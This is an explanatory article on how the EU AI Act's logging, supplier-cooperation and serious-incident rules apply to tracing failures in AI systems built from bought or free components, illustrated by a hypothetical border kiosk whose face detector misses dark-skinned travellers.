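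A company can't escape the high-risk rules by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems, including groups of linked agents, count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A purely procedural module can stay outside the rules if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. A kiosk's face detector would be unlikely to qualify, because the matcher receives only the faces that the detector finds.

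The three articles that matter most for failure attribution are *Article 12* on logs, *Article 25* on suppliers and *Article 73* on serious incidents. The text on the European Commission's website includes the amendments of July 2026.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't require a record of every component's input and output, although people reading agent transcripts need the inputs to judge many failures.

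Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement, for example through security cameras. For these systems, the log must record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A picture can't lead to a match if the software finds no face in it, so a provider could log everything on this list and still have no record of the people its detector missed. The general duty to log risks arguably covers these misses too, though not explicitly.

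Providers have to keep only the logs they control. According to Schnurr, a provider that reaches a model through an API usually can't see the supplier's logs. It can save its own requests and the replies, but it can't see which server handled a request. An investigator would have needed that information to find Anthropic's routing fault.

Technical logs can also miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to explain them.

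### What suppliers must share

Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't specify whether that includes test results or logs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

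The duty is clearer when a company takes over a whole system. A company becomes the new provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, Official Journal of the European Union), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out this cooperation. Where relevant, the cooperation now includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and giving it technical access for testing. The Omnibus did not add this list to the paragraph on component suppliers. The right to learn about failure modes will therefore be clearer for a company taking over a kiosk than for the kiosk's maker asking about a camera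 it bought. The Omnibus also added fines for breaching either paragraph.

Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need the written agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The exemption makes practical sense, because volunteers who publish a library often don't know who uses it. It excuses only the supplier, so a company that builds a free detector into a high-risk system is still responsible for how well the system works.

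The open-source exemption depends on the licence, so, as Schnurr points out, it doesn't cover the many web services that cost nothing to use but are not open source. An agent may call such a service for the first time in the middle of a task. Read literally, Article 25 would then require a written agreement with a company that doesn't know its service is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about that system.

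### Investigating a serious incident

A serious incident is one where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report such an incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

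The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and the AI system. It doesn't need to know which component was at fault, and its first report may be incomplete. This is sensible because finding the faulty component can take more than a week, as it did at Anthropic.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not, until it has informed the authorities, carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suppose a kiosk's maker suspects the detector, installs another one and deletes the old version and its settings. If the failures stop, nobody else can check why. The maker must notify the authorities before making this change, but it doesn't need to wait for their permission. It could test the new detector on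 copies of stored pictures before notifying them, because that leaves the kiosk unchanged.

This limit applies only to the system's provider. As Schnurr notes, Article 73 does not require component suppliers to cooperate in the investigation, so their help depends on Article 25 and the written agreement. A model supplier could update or withdraw the model during the investigation, leaving the provider unable to reproduce the failure. A careful provider would therefore require the supplier by contract to keep the old version available after an incident.

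Article 73 refers to "the causes of the incident" without defining how far the provider must trace them. In draft guidance on the article, the European Commission (2025) expects providers to preserve logs and be ready to supply a root-cause analysis, according to a summary by the consultancy RSM.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more detailed. It asks providers of the most capable models to report the chain of events behind a serious incident. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the report should also include a root-cause analysis describing the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs.

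Such an analysis can still miss the faulty component. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice because its retriever returned the wrong document. The model's provider may see the document in the prompt but not why the retriever chose it, while the system's provider can examine the retriever but not the model's internals. An authority would need information from both. If one company or group makes both the model and the system, its incident reports generally go to the AI Office under the Omnibus, which should make them easier to combine.

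### A border kiosk with a bought camera and a free detector

Suppose a company sells a kiosk to a country's border police. The kiosk uses another company's camera, a free face detector and the seller's own matcher, which searches a police database for the traveller. The kiosk often fails to find the faces of people with dark skin, as the OpenCV detector did in the Maryland tests.

This kiosk would probably be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people. The list excludes the verification of travel documents, so a gate that only compares a face with a passport may not be high-risk. Because travellers knowingly stand in front of the kiosk, Article 12's general logging duty would apply, but not its minimum list of what remote identification systems must log.

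| Evidence | Who has it | How an investigator could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from failed attempts | The kiosk company or the police, if the kiosk saves them | From the logs, though Article 12 doesn't mention failed attempts |
| How the camera sets exposure | The camera company | Through the kiosk company, if their agreement covers it |
| The detector's code | Anyone | By downloading it |
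| The detector's miss rate by skin tone | Perhaps nobody | By testing it |
| The matcher's scores and threshold | The kiosk company | From its documentation and logs |
| How often officers checked travellers by hand | The police | From their own records, if they kept any |

The free detector is easier to investigate than the camera, even though its developers have no obligations to the kiosk company. An auditor with the stored pictures could run the detector and several alternatives on them without asking permission, but might need the camera company's help to find out why the camera made some pictures too dark.

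The kiosk company has to document the whole system's accuracy, including for the specific groups it is meant for. The matcher's error rates alone would not be enough, so an authority should ask how many people from each group approached the kiosk and how many of them it identified.

An outside auditor's powers depend on who sent them. An auditor hired by the kiosk company gets whatever the contract allows. A researcher or campaign group can complain to the national authority but has no right under the Act to see the logs. The authority can demand documents and the data used to develop and test the system, as well as source code if other checks prove insufficient. A public body that enforces equality law can obtain documents through that authority. If the documents don't settle the matter, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test, which could include trying another detector.

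The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors only for the systems it supervises. The kiosk is not in either of the two main groups the Office supervises, which are systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they use and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
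| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logs and suppliers (Articles 12 and 25), for listed uses such as border control and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs and suppliers, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus set the last two dates. It did not postpone Article 73, but that article seems to apply to almost nobody yet, because it covers providers of high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

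The kiosk company already has one relevant duty. Schnurr explains that EU product-safety law requires the provider of any AI system, high-risk or not, to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty doesn't require the company to keep logs that would reveal such a danger.

The exemption for older systems could discourage repairs. If the company sells its first kiosk before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the detector might count as a significant change, which would make all the requirements apply at once, so the company would have a reason to keep the bad detector. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, such as this kiosk.

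### Should suppliers have to test their components?

Schnurr argues that suppliers' duties should be narrow. A supplier may not know that its component is in a high-risk system, and the same component may be harmless elsewhere. If the duties were broad or uncertain, suppliers might refuse to sell to makers of medical systems, for example, or receive many speculative requests. Components can also behave differently in combination, so the system's provider has to test the whole system anyway. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These members are not responsible for its conclusions, but companies that supply components would benefit from narrow duties.

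The argument for wider duties is that the provider often can't see enough of the supply chain. Schnurr cites several observers who conclude that providers in complex supply chains can't meet all their obligations alone. A supplier can run a test once that every buyer would otherwise have to repeat, and it may hear of failures in other systems that use the same component. The Act already sets a precedent by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, whatever system they end up in.

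A general duty to test would work better for some components than others. A matcher's bias can show up even in good photographs, so a supplier's own test can reveal it. But a supplier that tested the OpenCV detector only on posed portraits would have found almost nothing wrong.

A better first step would be to require paid component suppliers to disclose known limitations and failure modes, as is already required for whole systems. They should also have to say which pictures and groups of people they tested the component on. This would take suppliers little effort, because they would only have to share what they already know. If they had never tested the component on people with dark skin, the buyer would at least find that out before installing it.

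The company that builds free software into a product has to do the testing. That seems fair for the kiosk, since the company chose the detector and earns money from the result. The test also doesn't have to be expensive, because it can use stored pictures, as the Maryland comparison did.
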